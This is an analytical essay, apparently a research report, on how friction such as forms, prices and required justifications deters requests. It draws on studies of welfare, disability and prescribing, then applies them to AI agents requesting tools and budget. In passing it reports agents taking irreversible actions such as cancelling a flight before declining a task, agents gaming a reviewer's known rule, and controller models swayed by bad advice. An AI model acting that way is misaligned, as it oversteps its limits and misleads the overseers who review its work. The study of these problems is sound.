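| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery possible or expected | 17% |
| Approved at first, recovery not expected | 3.3% |

The most severely disabled people kept applying, as the screening theory predicts, but so did people whom the agency would never approve. Applications fell most among people in between. Unlike the richer Indonesian households, the people with no real case seem not to have expected a refusal, or not to have minded one. Many in the second row had a good claim but faced a first refusal and an appeal, so help with the paperwork may have mattered most to them. The closings also deterred 14% of applicants who had not finished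 high school but only 5% of college graduates. Some of the groups with the greatest need were the least able to cope with the paperwork, which contradicts the premise that friction should weigh no more heavily on them.

Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the lost applications to longer drives, 54% to congestion at the neighbouring offices and 42% to other burdens of changing offices. Applications also fell, by 4.6%, in areas those neighbouring offices already served, even though their own office stayed open. The closings lengthened the wait for walk-in visitors by less than five minutes on average and the processing of a claim by about three days. For these delays to explain the fall, people on the verge of applying would have to value their time at about $100 an hour.

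Whether the closings did harm overall depends on whom the programme is meant to help. Under the agency's own standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs were 5.4 times the benefits. If only the most severe cases count as deserving, the benefits exceed the costs, because the closings deterred few such people and saved money on everyone else.

### Asking doctors to write down a reason

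Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a trial whose results Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, assumes that many doctors know the guidelines and prescribe anyway. Most earlier campaigns assumed that doctors didn't know the guidelines.

The trial tested three interventions. In the first, called accountable justification, the prescribing software showed the guideline and asked the clinician to justify the antibiotic. The second suggested alternatives, such as a non-prescription medicine. The third told clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of their peers. The trial randomly assigned each medical practice to one of the eight possible combinations, including none, so the effect of each intervention can be estimated by comparing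 practices that had it with practices that didn't.

The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more in practices with the justification requirement than in practices without it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1 points). This figure covers prescriptions for conditions that don't call for antibiotics, so it is good evidence that the requirement deterred poor requests. It does not show how many useful prescriptions the requirement would deter if it applied to every prescription. Because the prompt depended on the diagnosis, a clinician could in principle have avoided it by recording a different one.

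An operator who only compares behavior before and after requiring written reasons could credit the requirement with a change it may not have caused. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, the prescribing rate for conditions that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before to 5.2% during the trial. None of the three interventions, including written reasons, was significantly associated with that fall, though the pilot was too small to rule out a large effect. All the clinicians had completed a course on the guidelines beforehand and knew they were in a trial, so prescribing could have fallen without the interventions.

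In children's medicine, too, interventions that hold prescribers accountable or give them feedback on their performance have reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools, according to *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials. If a digital prompt works mainly because someone may read the answer, the same prompt could do much less where nobody reads it.

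A hard-stop alert goes further than a request for reasons because it blocks a drug order instead of warning about it. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one in a randomized trial and stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that patients needed. Such an alert can succeed as measured by blocked orders and still harm some patients, so someone has to follow up on what happened to the patients whose orders it blocked.

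### When a doctor needs the insurer's approval

Prior authorization combines a form, a wait and a reviewer. An insurer agrees to pay for certain drugs only after the patient's doctor explains why the patient needs them. The doctor usually answers yes-or-no questions and attaches medical records, and a decision generally takes one to five business days. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied the practice in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

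Brot and colleagues studied people with low incomes who paid almost nothing for covered drugs. Medicare assigns many of these people to a drug plan at random if they don't choose one, and 91% stayed in the plan they were assigned. Some plans required authorization for a given drug, while others covered it without authorization. They could therefore compare similar people who differed only by chance in whether their doctor had to fill in an authorization form.

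The requirement reduced use of the restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Those who took none are the greater concern, though some of them may not have needed a drug. The estimates of the effect on their health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a substantial benefit. The reductions were somewhat smaller for types of drug with high medical benefits, which suggests some selectivity. They were also slightly larger for non-white and older patients, and nothing suggests that those patients needed their drugs less.

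The requirements saved about $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork, for a net saving of $86. Brot and colleagues compared this saving with what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. They could not observe which patients valued the drugs least, so they worked out two cases.

| Who goes without the drug | Value of the lost drugs | Net saving | Balance |
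|---|---|---|---|
| The patients who value it least | $56 | $86 | +$30 |
| A random group of patients | $207 | $86 | −$121 |

The balance in the last column is a simple subtraction that treats all drug spending as a real cost, and Brot and colleagues get varying results from other measures of welfare. Still, the two rows correspond to selective deterrence and general suppression, with the same fall in use and the same savings. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on which row is closer to the truth, which can't be determined from the data.

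The requirement's effect also depends on which drugs it covers. In 2015 insurers imposed it on about 4% of prescriptions, which accounted for 20% of spending. These were mostly expensive drugs with few users, so each deterred prescription saved a lot of money, and few doctors had to complete forms for patients who would get the drug anyway. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending the requirement to every drug, the extra paperwork cost more than it saved, which is another case where extending friction has a different effect from introducing it.

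Brot and colleagues contrast their results with research on forms that beneficiaries must complete themselves, which has tended to find that the forms deter valuable uses. They suggest that friction works better when it extracts information than when it relies on burden alone, and they cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from monitoring. The Indonesian results fit this view, since the trip was useful mainly because a test followed it. But disability applicants also faced a thorough review, and the office closings still deterred the wrong people. A reviewer helps to sort requests only if requesters can predict the decision and cope with the process.

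### What carries over to software agents

Expected refusals are the mechanism most likely to carry over to AI agents. An operator can tell an agent in a few sentences what reviewers approve, much as facilitators told Indonesian villagers. The program targeted poor households better because villagers had only a rough idea of the formula. Alatas and colleagues estimate that about half of the households knew which assets counted. If all had known, the average beneficiary would have been about 5% richer, because more of the richer households that scored as poor would have applied. An agent that knows a reviewer's exact rule could likewise make requests that satisfy the rule but aren't worth granting.

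Having to write out reasons is unlikely to burden AI agents as it burdens people. Brot and colleagues studied patients who paid almost nothing for prescriptions and whose doctors had to do the paperwork for prior authorization. They estimate that this requirement reduced demand as much as adding $441 to the price of each prescription. A survey they cite found that medical practices spent an average of 20.4 staff hours per doctor per week on such requests in 2009. A language model can complete the same form with very little compute, and it doesn't tire after completing many of them.

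Small steps also deter people far more than the time they take would suggest. One extra step cut enrolments by a third, and a wait of a few minutes deterred people as much as a much larger burden would. Procrastination, forgetfulness and dislike of paperwork may explain this, and agents have no obvious equivalent. A trivial form might still deter one if the agent learned in training to avoid anything that interrupts its work. The size of the human response is therefore a poor guide to the size of an agent's.

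Shame and reputation are harder to reproduce, though shame mattered less in these studies than one might expect. When 237 Indonesian households were asked why they had not applied, only one chose an answer about being seen as poor. Reputation probably mattered more to the doctors, who would have to defend a bad reason to colleagues they would see again. An agent that doesn't remember its previous sessions has no such reputation to protect. An operator could create something similar by telling the agent that poor justifications go on a record and will limit its later permissions.

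When an agent requests a resource, it resembles the doctor, who fills in the form, more than the patient, who gains or loses from the drug. If the agent abandons a useful request, most of the loss falls on its user. An agent that can't easily get one tool may substitute another that is nearly as good, as Brot and colleagues found in their study, or it may carry on without either. A log of requests for the first tool looks the same in both cases.

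The congestion finding also applies wherever people review agents' requests. One team's new approval gate can delay every other team that relies on the same reviewers, just as the office closings caused delays in neighbouring areas.

Finally, the field studies measure differences between people. Richer households stayed at home and poorer ones made the trip, based on what each knew about its own circumstances. By contrast, an operator often runs many copies of one model, with the same training and similar instructions. Friction then has to separate good requests from bad ones made by the same agent. The copies may also react more uniformly than households in a village, so a small increase in friction could change nothing or stop a whole class of requests at once.

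## How to measure which requests were deterred

An operator who adds friction can easily measure how many requests the agent makes, what share of them reviewers approve and how many tasks succeed, but can't tell from these figures which requests the friction deterred. In the earlier example with 100 requests, Rules A and B both halved the number of requests but had opposite effects on net value.

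Approval rates can mislead too. Suppose a reviewer approves every good request and refuses every poor one. Rule B leaves 38 good requests and 12 poor ones, for an approval rate of 76%. A much harsher rule that leaves 4 good requests and 1 poor one has an approval rate of 80%, even though it deters 36 of the 40 good requests. If the reviewer approves everything, the rate is 100% under both rules.

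Average success can stay level because few tasks depend on the resource, or because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. To know what a deterred request was worth, the operator has to compare the task's results with and without the resource.

### Running each task with and without the resource

The difference between those two results is the request's true utility. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it for the April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

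They put each question to a model in three ways. In the No Tool run, the model had to answer by itself. In the Always Tool run, it had to use a tool, either web search or a calculator. In the Self-Decision run, it read a description of the tool and chose whether to use it. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. If s_NT(x) is the No Tool score on question x and s_AT(x) is the Always Tool score, the tool's utility is

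Δ(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x).

The model needs the tool if its score without it, s_NT(x), is below an acceptable level. The tool can raise the score by at most 1 − s_NT(x), so if the model already scores 1, using the tool can't improve the score but could lower it.

If calls are free, the best policy in hindsight is to use the tool wherever the gain Δ(x) is positive. If calls have a cost, the model should make one only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If the model can make at most K calls, it does best to use them on the K questions with the largest positive gains, and the sum of those gains is the maximum it can achieve. Wu and colleagues compare this maximum with the sum of Δ(x) over the first K questions on which the model chose to call the tool.

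In one test, Wu and colleagues asked for a paragraph about each of 500 entities, such as people, places and products, taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of claims it judged correct. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers and accepted at least 92% of them. The researchers consider this review only a limited check.

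| Model | No Tool | Always Tool | Self-Decision (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Search barely changes GPT-5.5's average score because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Choosing in hindsight when to search scores 0.09 more than never searching, so the searches that helped added about 0.09 to the average and those that hurt took away about 0.08. A search also hurt GPT-OSS-120B on a paragraph about "Sky Blue". It scored 1 when it described the colour from memory, but 0.58 when it searched and wrote about football clubs with that nickname.

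The same figures show how well a model chooses when to search. Searching on every question raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.15. When the model decided for itself, it searched on 30% of the questions and gained 0.11. Those searches therefore added about 0.37 per question, while the ones it skipped would have added about 0.06. GPT-5.5 searched slightly more often and gained nothing measurable, so its choices were hardly better than chance. On another set of 314 short factual questions, search helped GPT-5.5 on 11%, but it searched on 49%.

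Asking the model what it needs is unreliable. Before showing each model any tools, Wu and colleagues asked whether it needed help, and the answers often conflicted with both the model's later choice and the measured utility. GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated its need and sometimes underestimated it.

### What happened when searches had a price

Wu and colleagues also told the models that each search had a price and that they had $10,000 for all the questions. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they tended to overspend, even when the prompt stated how many searches remained. When they had to work that out themselves, none kept its searching under control. Under the tightest budgets, some models found the one question on which search helped most. As the budget grew, their choices matched the best allocation less and less.

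That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best allocation is chosen using all 500 questions at once, while the model receives them one at a time. Even a model that judged the current question perfectly would do worse than the best allocation.

Luck may also inflate the hindsight scores. If search made no difference and each answer had an even chance of being right, picking the better of two runs afterwards would score 0.75 instead of 0.5. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may be due to chance. An operator can avoid this error by running each version several times. Half the runs are used to decide which questions benefit from search, and the other half to measure by how much.

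To apply the method to friction, the operator adds a run in which the model decides for itself with the friction in place. The operator can then compare Δ(x) for the calls the model no longer makes with Δ(x) for the calls it still makes.

### Copying an agent in the middle of a task

Each of these questions involves at most one call. In a longer task, a request's value depends on what the agent has already done. A second search may be worth a lot if the first one failed and nothing if the first one found the answer. The operator can account for this by saving the agent's state just before it decides whether to make a request and running several copies from that point.

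*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes such a method for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. The software restores a saved state containing the instructions, the tool schemas and all the messages so far. It changes one thing, such as the agent's action or a tool's result, and lets the agent continue many times. Shah then compares the spread of outcomes. Some copies make the same decision again with nothing else changed, which shows how much outcomes vary on their own. The demonstrations use simulated tools. With real tools, an operator would also have to restore files and databases, and could not take back a sent email.

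The operator measures deterrence by running copies of the agent with and without the friction and counting how many in each group make the request. To measure the resource's value, the operator grants it to some copies, withholds it from others and compares the results. In this invented example, the operator runs 100 copies with friction and 100 without it from each of three saved states.

| What the resource adds | Requests without friction | Requests with friction | Deterred |
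|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| 4 units | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 unit | 70 | 20 | 50 |

The friction is selective, since the 70 requests it deters are worth 2.1 units on average and the 150 that remain are worth 5.9. If each request costs 3 units to grant, deterring those 70 saves 210 units and loses about 150 units of value. The friction still does harm when it deters requests where the resource would add 4 units, because those requests are worth more than they cost.

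The agent's choices are partly random, so nobody can tell whether friction deterred a particular copy from making a request. The operator instead measures how friction changes the probability of a request.

Copies made just before a decision leave out some of the effect, because an agent that knows from the start that approvals take an hour may already have planned its work to avoid them. To measure that part, the operator also has to run copies from the beginning of the task.

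### How many repetitions are enough

Two runs of the same agent can end differently under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents based on three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on 500 programming problems, ten times in each configuration. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

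Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. On one problem, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in outside services.

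A single comparison is weak evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an apparent difference between configurations that did not hold up over three runs of each. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays a search agent from a logged point with one document removed and attributes every later change in the agent's behavior to the removal. That inference needs repeated runs, because the agent might have acted differently on a replay even with the document in place.

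The number of repetitions depends on the size of the effect. Let σ be the standard deviation between passes and D the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each version of the agent needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/D²

passes. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 percentage points, which means 9 passes through all 500 problems to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 passes to detect a difference of 1 point.

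Valuing a single request can take far more runs. If the resource raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the operator needs almost 400 runs with it and as many without it, but about 7 of each are enough if it raises the chance from 20% to 80%. Estimating the average value of a group of similar requests is usually more practical.

Giving both copies the same random draws can reduce noise, but it can also hide a real effect. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this with a simple model. An agent looks something up, then acts on the result nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Half of the final score depends directly on the lookup and half on the action. When the draw makes the agent do the opposite, a better lookup raises one half of the score and lowers the other by the same amount. The comparison therefore shows exactly zero effect in about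 one run in ten, even though the lookup matters. A zero difference in one pair doesn't prove that a request was worthless.

### Waiving friction at random

An operator can measure what friction deters in live work by removing it from a random share of sessions, much as Alatas and colleagues varied the application process between Indonesian villages. The operator has to remove the friction before the agent reads about it. If the software waives a form only after the agent starts a request, the agents that the form deters never get the waiver.

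Suppose sessions with friction average 3 requests and produce results worth 50 units, while sessions without it average 5 requests and produce results worth 54. Dividing the 4 units lost by the 2 requests deterred gives an average value of 2 units per deterred request. If granting each one uses resources worth 3 units, the friction saves 6 units per session and loses 4. The operator can work this out without knowing which requests were deterred. When the result is a test score, the same division gives the accuracy lost per call saved.

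The calculation assumes that friction affects results only by removing requests. That assumption is wrong if writing a justification also improves the agent's plan, or if a fee leaves the agent with less budget for other work. The two groups can also interfere with each other if they share reviewers, because sessions with friction waived make more requests, so the other sessions wait longer. Randomising whole teams, each with its own reviewers, avoids this.

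To tell whether the deterrence was selective, the operator also needs to know how valuable the remaining requests are. One way to measure this is to refuse a small random share of them in work where a refusal does no serious harm.

### Telling better judgement from greater reluctance

An agent may make fewer poor requests because it recognises them better or because it has become more reluctant to request anything. Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. The operator sorts opportunities into those where a request is worth its cost and those where it isn't. The hit rate, H, is the share of worthwhile opportunities at which the agent makes the request. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other opportunities at which it does so. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas

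d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95% and −0.84 for 20%. The sensitivity d′ ("d prime") is higher when the agent distinguishes good requests from poor ones more accurately. The criterion c is positive when the agent is reluctant to act and negative when it acts readily.

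In the 100-request example, Rule A keeps 50% of the good requests and 50% of the poor ones, so d′ is 0. Rule B keeps 95% of the good requests and 20% of the poor ones, so d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1.7 to 3.2.

Dong and colleagues give an example of why accuracy alone is not enough. On When2Call, a test of when models should use tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely calls a tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls one on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Friction that made both models call tools less often would probably help Phi-3.5-mini and harm gemma-2-9b.

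### Why a price cannot replace better judgement

A price raises the estimated value that a request must have before the agent makes it, but gives the agent no new information about what the request will achieve. Hits and false alarms therefore fall together, along the curve z(H) = d′ + z(F) for an agent with a given d′. The table applies this to the earlier 40 good and 60 poor requests, with the price rising from row to row. Each good request adds 7 units of net value and each poor one subtracts 2.

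| Poor requests made | Good requests made (d′ = 1) | Net value (d′ = 1) | Good requests made (d′ = 2) | Net value (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 98% | 173 | 99.9% | 179 |
| 50% | 84% | 176 | 98% | 214 |
| 31% | 69% | 157 | 93% | 224 |
| 16% | 50% | 121 | 84% | 217 |

If the agent made every request, the net value would be 160. At d′ = 1, adding enough friction to cut the share of poor requests that the agent still makes from 84% to 50% deters 3.8 poor requests for every good one, slightly more than the 3.5 needed to break even. The next increase deters only 1.9 poor requests for every good one and lowers the net value. Friction can deter selectively without improving the agent's judgement, but each increase is less selective than the last. The highest net value an agent can reach is about 179 at d′ = 1 and 224 at d′ = 2.

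Reflection or better information could raise the whole curve by improving the agent's estimates. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would need the search tool. With a limit of 200 searches for the 500 entities, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.74 when it used them on the first 200 entities for which it chose to search, and 0.78 when the classifier selected the entities. Similar classifiers that predicted whether a search would help were much less reliable.

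Dong and colleagues show that a model's readiness to act can change without its judgement improving. They altered the internal activations of five open models to make them act more readily, the opposite of what friction does. On 600 When2Call examples, Mistral-Small-24B went from calling a tool 37% of the time to 55%, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. They also trained four models on correct answers to questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Accuracy on new, similar questions rose by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over to other tests.

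Neither experiment used a price, and a price might improve judgement if it makes an agent think harder. An operator can check by measuring d′ at several prices. If d′ stays the same while c rises, the price has only made the agent more reluctant.

Because d′ weights all good requests equally, an agent that misses the most valuable one scores the same as an agent that misses a marginal one. The operator therefore also needs to measure the average value of the deterred requests.

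### Separating deterrence from refusal

To distinguish deterred requests from refused ones, the software has to log each tool call as soon as the model produces it, before a form appears or a reviewer sees the request. It can then record whether the agent abandons the form, withdraws the request while waiting, or receives a refusal.

For example, agents might make 100 requests without friction. With a form and a reviewer, they start 60, submit 50 and get approval for 40. The log records the 10 requests they abandoned at the form and the 10 the reviewer refused, but not the 40 they never started. The operator can detect those only by comparing sessions with and without friction.

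The log should record what agents do as well as what they report, because an agent's final message can make it look cautious even if it has already acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found agents that took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, and only then declined the task because of a problem they could have noticed earlier.

### Testing reviewers with planted requests

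Even a complete log doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right requests. The operator can test this by planting known bad requests among the ordinary ones, along with similar requests that deserve approval. The good requests are just as necessary, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one.

Liu and colleagues' test for agents could serve as a template. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should carry out one version and decline or query the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing piece of information or a record that contradicts the instructions. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair entirely right, and choosing at random gets at most 25% of pairs right on average. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

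In 37% of the pairs, the problem becomes apparent only after the agent has used a tool. A reviewer who sees only a one-sentence justification may be unable to notice it. The planted requests should include some with this kind of problem, so that the operator can tell whether the reviewer is careless or lacks information.

The same formulas apply to reviewers. A reviewer who approves 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones has a d′ of 2.1. Even if a reviewer catches all 20 requests planted in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 planted requests without missing any.

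Planted requests must resemble ordinary ones, and they should be rare, because a reviewer who expects a test may read more carefully than usual. The software must also block the requested action if the reviewer approves it.

### Counting requests that come back in another form

A deterred request may return in another form, which is called displacement. An agent charged for web searches might download the same pages with a command. An agent that has to wait for permission to read a file might ask a colleague's agent for a copy. If the operator logs only searches and permission requests, both cases look like a drop in resource use.

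To count displacement, the operator compares the agent's use of all scarce resources, including computing, other tools and people's time, with and without friction. It helps to group requests by purpose, such as finding a fact, rather than by tool. Bundling needs a separate measure because it reduces the number of requests while widening the agent's access. The comparison should also continue after the session ends, since an agent may put off a request until the next session.

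Displacement can save money when a cheaper substitute works nearly as well, as when patients in Brot and colleagues' study switched to another drug of the same type. The value measurement should therefore let the agent use its usual substitutes when it lacks the resource, or it will overstate how much the agent loses. Wu and colleagues' No Tool runs had no substitute for the tool, which suits a short question but could exaggerate the value of one tool to an agent that has twenty.

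### When selective friction still loses value

Friction can do harm even when it selectively deters the less valuable requests. Suppose the deterred requests are worth 4 units on average, the remaining ones are worth 6, and granting any request uses resources worth 3. Each deterred request then means an average loss of 1 unit of net value. To judge the benefit of friction, the operator has to compare the value of the deferred requests with the value of the resources they would have used, not with the value of the other requests.

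The burden on the remaining requests counts too. In the example of random waivers, friction removed two requests per session, saving 6 units and losing 4, for a net gain of 2. Suppose one of the two returns as a download that costs 1 unit, and each of the three remaining requests needs a justification that costs 0.5 units to write and read. The download reduces the gain to 1 unit, and the justifications turn it into a loss of 0.5. The operator would then be better off without the friction, even though it deters the right requests.

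These sums need a common unit. If a search costs a few cents and raises a factuality score by 0.1, the operator has to decide how much money that improvement is worth. An operator who is unsure can calculate the value at which the friction breaks even and judge whether the real value is likely to be higher or lower.

### A test that combines the methods

To decide whether its coding agent should have to justify requests for extra computing, a company could take several hundred past tasks and run each one several times with the extra computing and several times without. It would use half of these runs to sort the tasks by whether the computing is worth its cost, and the other half to measure the computing's value. Before starting, the company would write down the cost of a request and the result that would make it keep the requirement.

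The agent would then attempt the tasks under four conditions, in random order and with no memory of earlier attempts.

| Condition | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| No friction | The requests the agent would otherwise make |
| A stated price | Whether a price makes the agent more reluctant or improves its judgement |
| A justification that nobody reads | The effect of effort and reflection |
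| A justification that a reviewer reads and may refuse | The further effect of expected refusals |

In the fourth condition, the instructions must tell the agent how the reviewer decides, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to expect refusals. The reviewer would also receive planted requests mixed in with the agent's own. For each condition, the company would calculate d′, c, the average value of the deterred and remaining requests, and the cost of everything the agent used instead. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 84% to 74% takes about 260 worthwhile opportunities per condition, and more if many of them repeat the same task.

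If a condition does better than the others, the company could introduce it and keep waiving it for a random 5% or 10% of sessions. Comparing those sessions with the rest would show whether the result holds on live work and after the model changes. Dong and colleagues found that version 2501 of Mistral-Small-24B was reluctant to act on their test, while version 2506, which is the same size, acted too readily. Friction that suited the later version could have made the earlier one worse.

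## Experiments with budgets and prices

Researchers have tried parts of such a test. They have shown agents a running count of their spending, capped their tool calls, deducted points for purchases and trained them with a penalty per call. Most of the researchers did not measure the value of the individual requests that agents stopped making, so readers have to infer it from how the results changed.

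### A token counter that changed nothing

In 2026, Ramp, which sells spend-management software, tested whether coding agents use fewer tokens when they can see their budget. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* is mainly about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The agent's only tool was a command line, and its budget was 50,000 tokens per task. Its prompt contained a live count of the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task.

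The counter did not meaningfully change success rates, spending or the number of turns, and no agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. Ramp then added a grade that fell as the agent used more tokens, again without effect. Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in more than 5,000 turns.

The agent ignored the request tool, but friction is unlikely to have deterred it, since Ramp mentions no fee or form for using the tool. Some requests would have been worth making, because Ramp later identified 50 runs that had hit the limit and would have succeeded with more tokens.

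Ramp suggests that training doesn't reward models for frugality, so a displayed cost doesn't influence any particular decision. It concludes that spending controls belong outside the agent, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such controls. The article gives no figures for spending or success with and without the counter, so readers can't tell how small an effect Ramp could have detected.

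### A meter that led to more searches

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that a meter made the agent request more. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer. Their Budget Tracker shows the agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. It also includes advice on using the tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what is available, so the experiment tests the meter and advice together.

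| Cap on each tool | Tracker | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that the tracker gave similar accuracy with 40% fewer searches, but they were comparing an agent that had the tracker and a cap of 10 to one that had no tracker and a cap of 100. When both agents had a cap of 10, the one with the tracker made 8% more searches and opened 82% more pages. The extra requests seem to have been useful, since the agent got 2.5 more questions right per hundred and spent 1.6 cents more per question, or about 64 cents per extra correct answer. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 without the tracker cost about $2 per extra correct answer.

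These accuracy figures are noisy. Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question but 2.1 points of accuracy, and that gain is probably mostly chance. Still, the tracker also raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, so it probably helps a little.

The same data give a rough estimate of how useful the searches removed by a low cap are. Without any tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of the questions correctly. With a cap of 10 and no tracker, 7.87 searches added 4.0 points, or about 0.5 points each. The 6.37 additional searches under a cap of 100 added 2.3 points, or about 0.4 points each. The low cap therefore removed searches nearly as useful as those it allowed, which is close to general suppression, although the difference is too small to measure reliably here. Without the tracker, an agent couldn't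 see how much of its budget remained, so the cap cut off its searches rather than deterring them.

### Making the agent choose at the limit

Because the agent ignored its budget, Ramp next made it choose at the token limit between extending the run and ending it. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. It gave coherent reasons in both cases, but they depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the state of the work.

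The agent had little reason to stop, because denying itself more tokens meant failing a task it had been told to finish, and it gained nothing from the tokens it saved. The neutral wording made it more willing to stop, but Ramp doesn't report whether the runs it stopped would have failed anyway, so the 18-point fall could be selective deterrence or general suppression.

### Giving the decision to another model

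Ramp then gave the decision to a second model, the controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the software froze the run and showed the controller the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. The controller did not see the agent's own assessment of its progress.

Ramp gave the controller 1 point for approving an extension if the run would go on to succeed, 0 if it would fail, and half a point for denying it in either case. The average score for approving equals the run's chance of success, so the controller should approve when that chance is above 1/2. This in effect sets the price of an extension at half the value of a finished task.

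The test set contained 100 frozen runs, half of which would succeed with more budget and half of which would fail. A controller that always approved, always denied or tossed a coin would be right about 50% of the time. To do reliably better, a controller must distinguish the two kinds of run.

| Controller | Approved, of runs that would succeed | Approved, of runs that would fail | Correct overall | Correct after bad advice | Correct after good advice |
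|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 52% | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 48% | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 38% | 67% | 34% | 90% |

With 100 cases, a controller that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did better, with a d′ of about 0.8 and 0.9. Ramp's figures imply that the other four approved between 53% and 59% of runs, although Ramp writes that they approved almost every time. Their decisions had little to do with whether a run would have succeeded. GPT-5.4, for example, refused 42% of the runs that would have succeeded and 40% of those that would have failed. Using it as a gate would stop good and bad requests about equally, which is the same pattern as general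 suppression but produced by refusals.

The last two columns show the results after Ramp added a brief recommendation from "a colleague". Bad advice reduced Opus 4.7's accuracy from 67% to 34% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 56% to 6%. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 changed little either way. Ramp attributes this partly to the model's tendency to approve regardless. An agent that sends written reasons to such a controller could have the same influence as the colleague.

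The controllers had no difficulty with the arithmetic, but most lacked a good estimate of p, a run's chance of success. When Ramp told them p for each run, all six were right every time. They scored between 52% and 62% when it told them only that about half of such runs succeed, since this doesn't distinguish one run from another.

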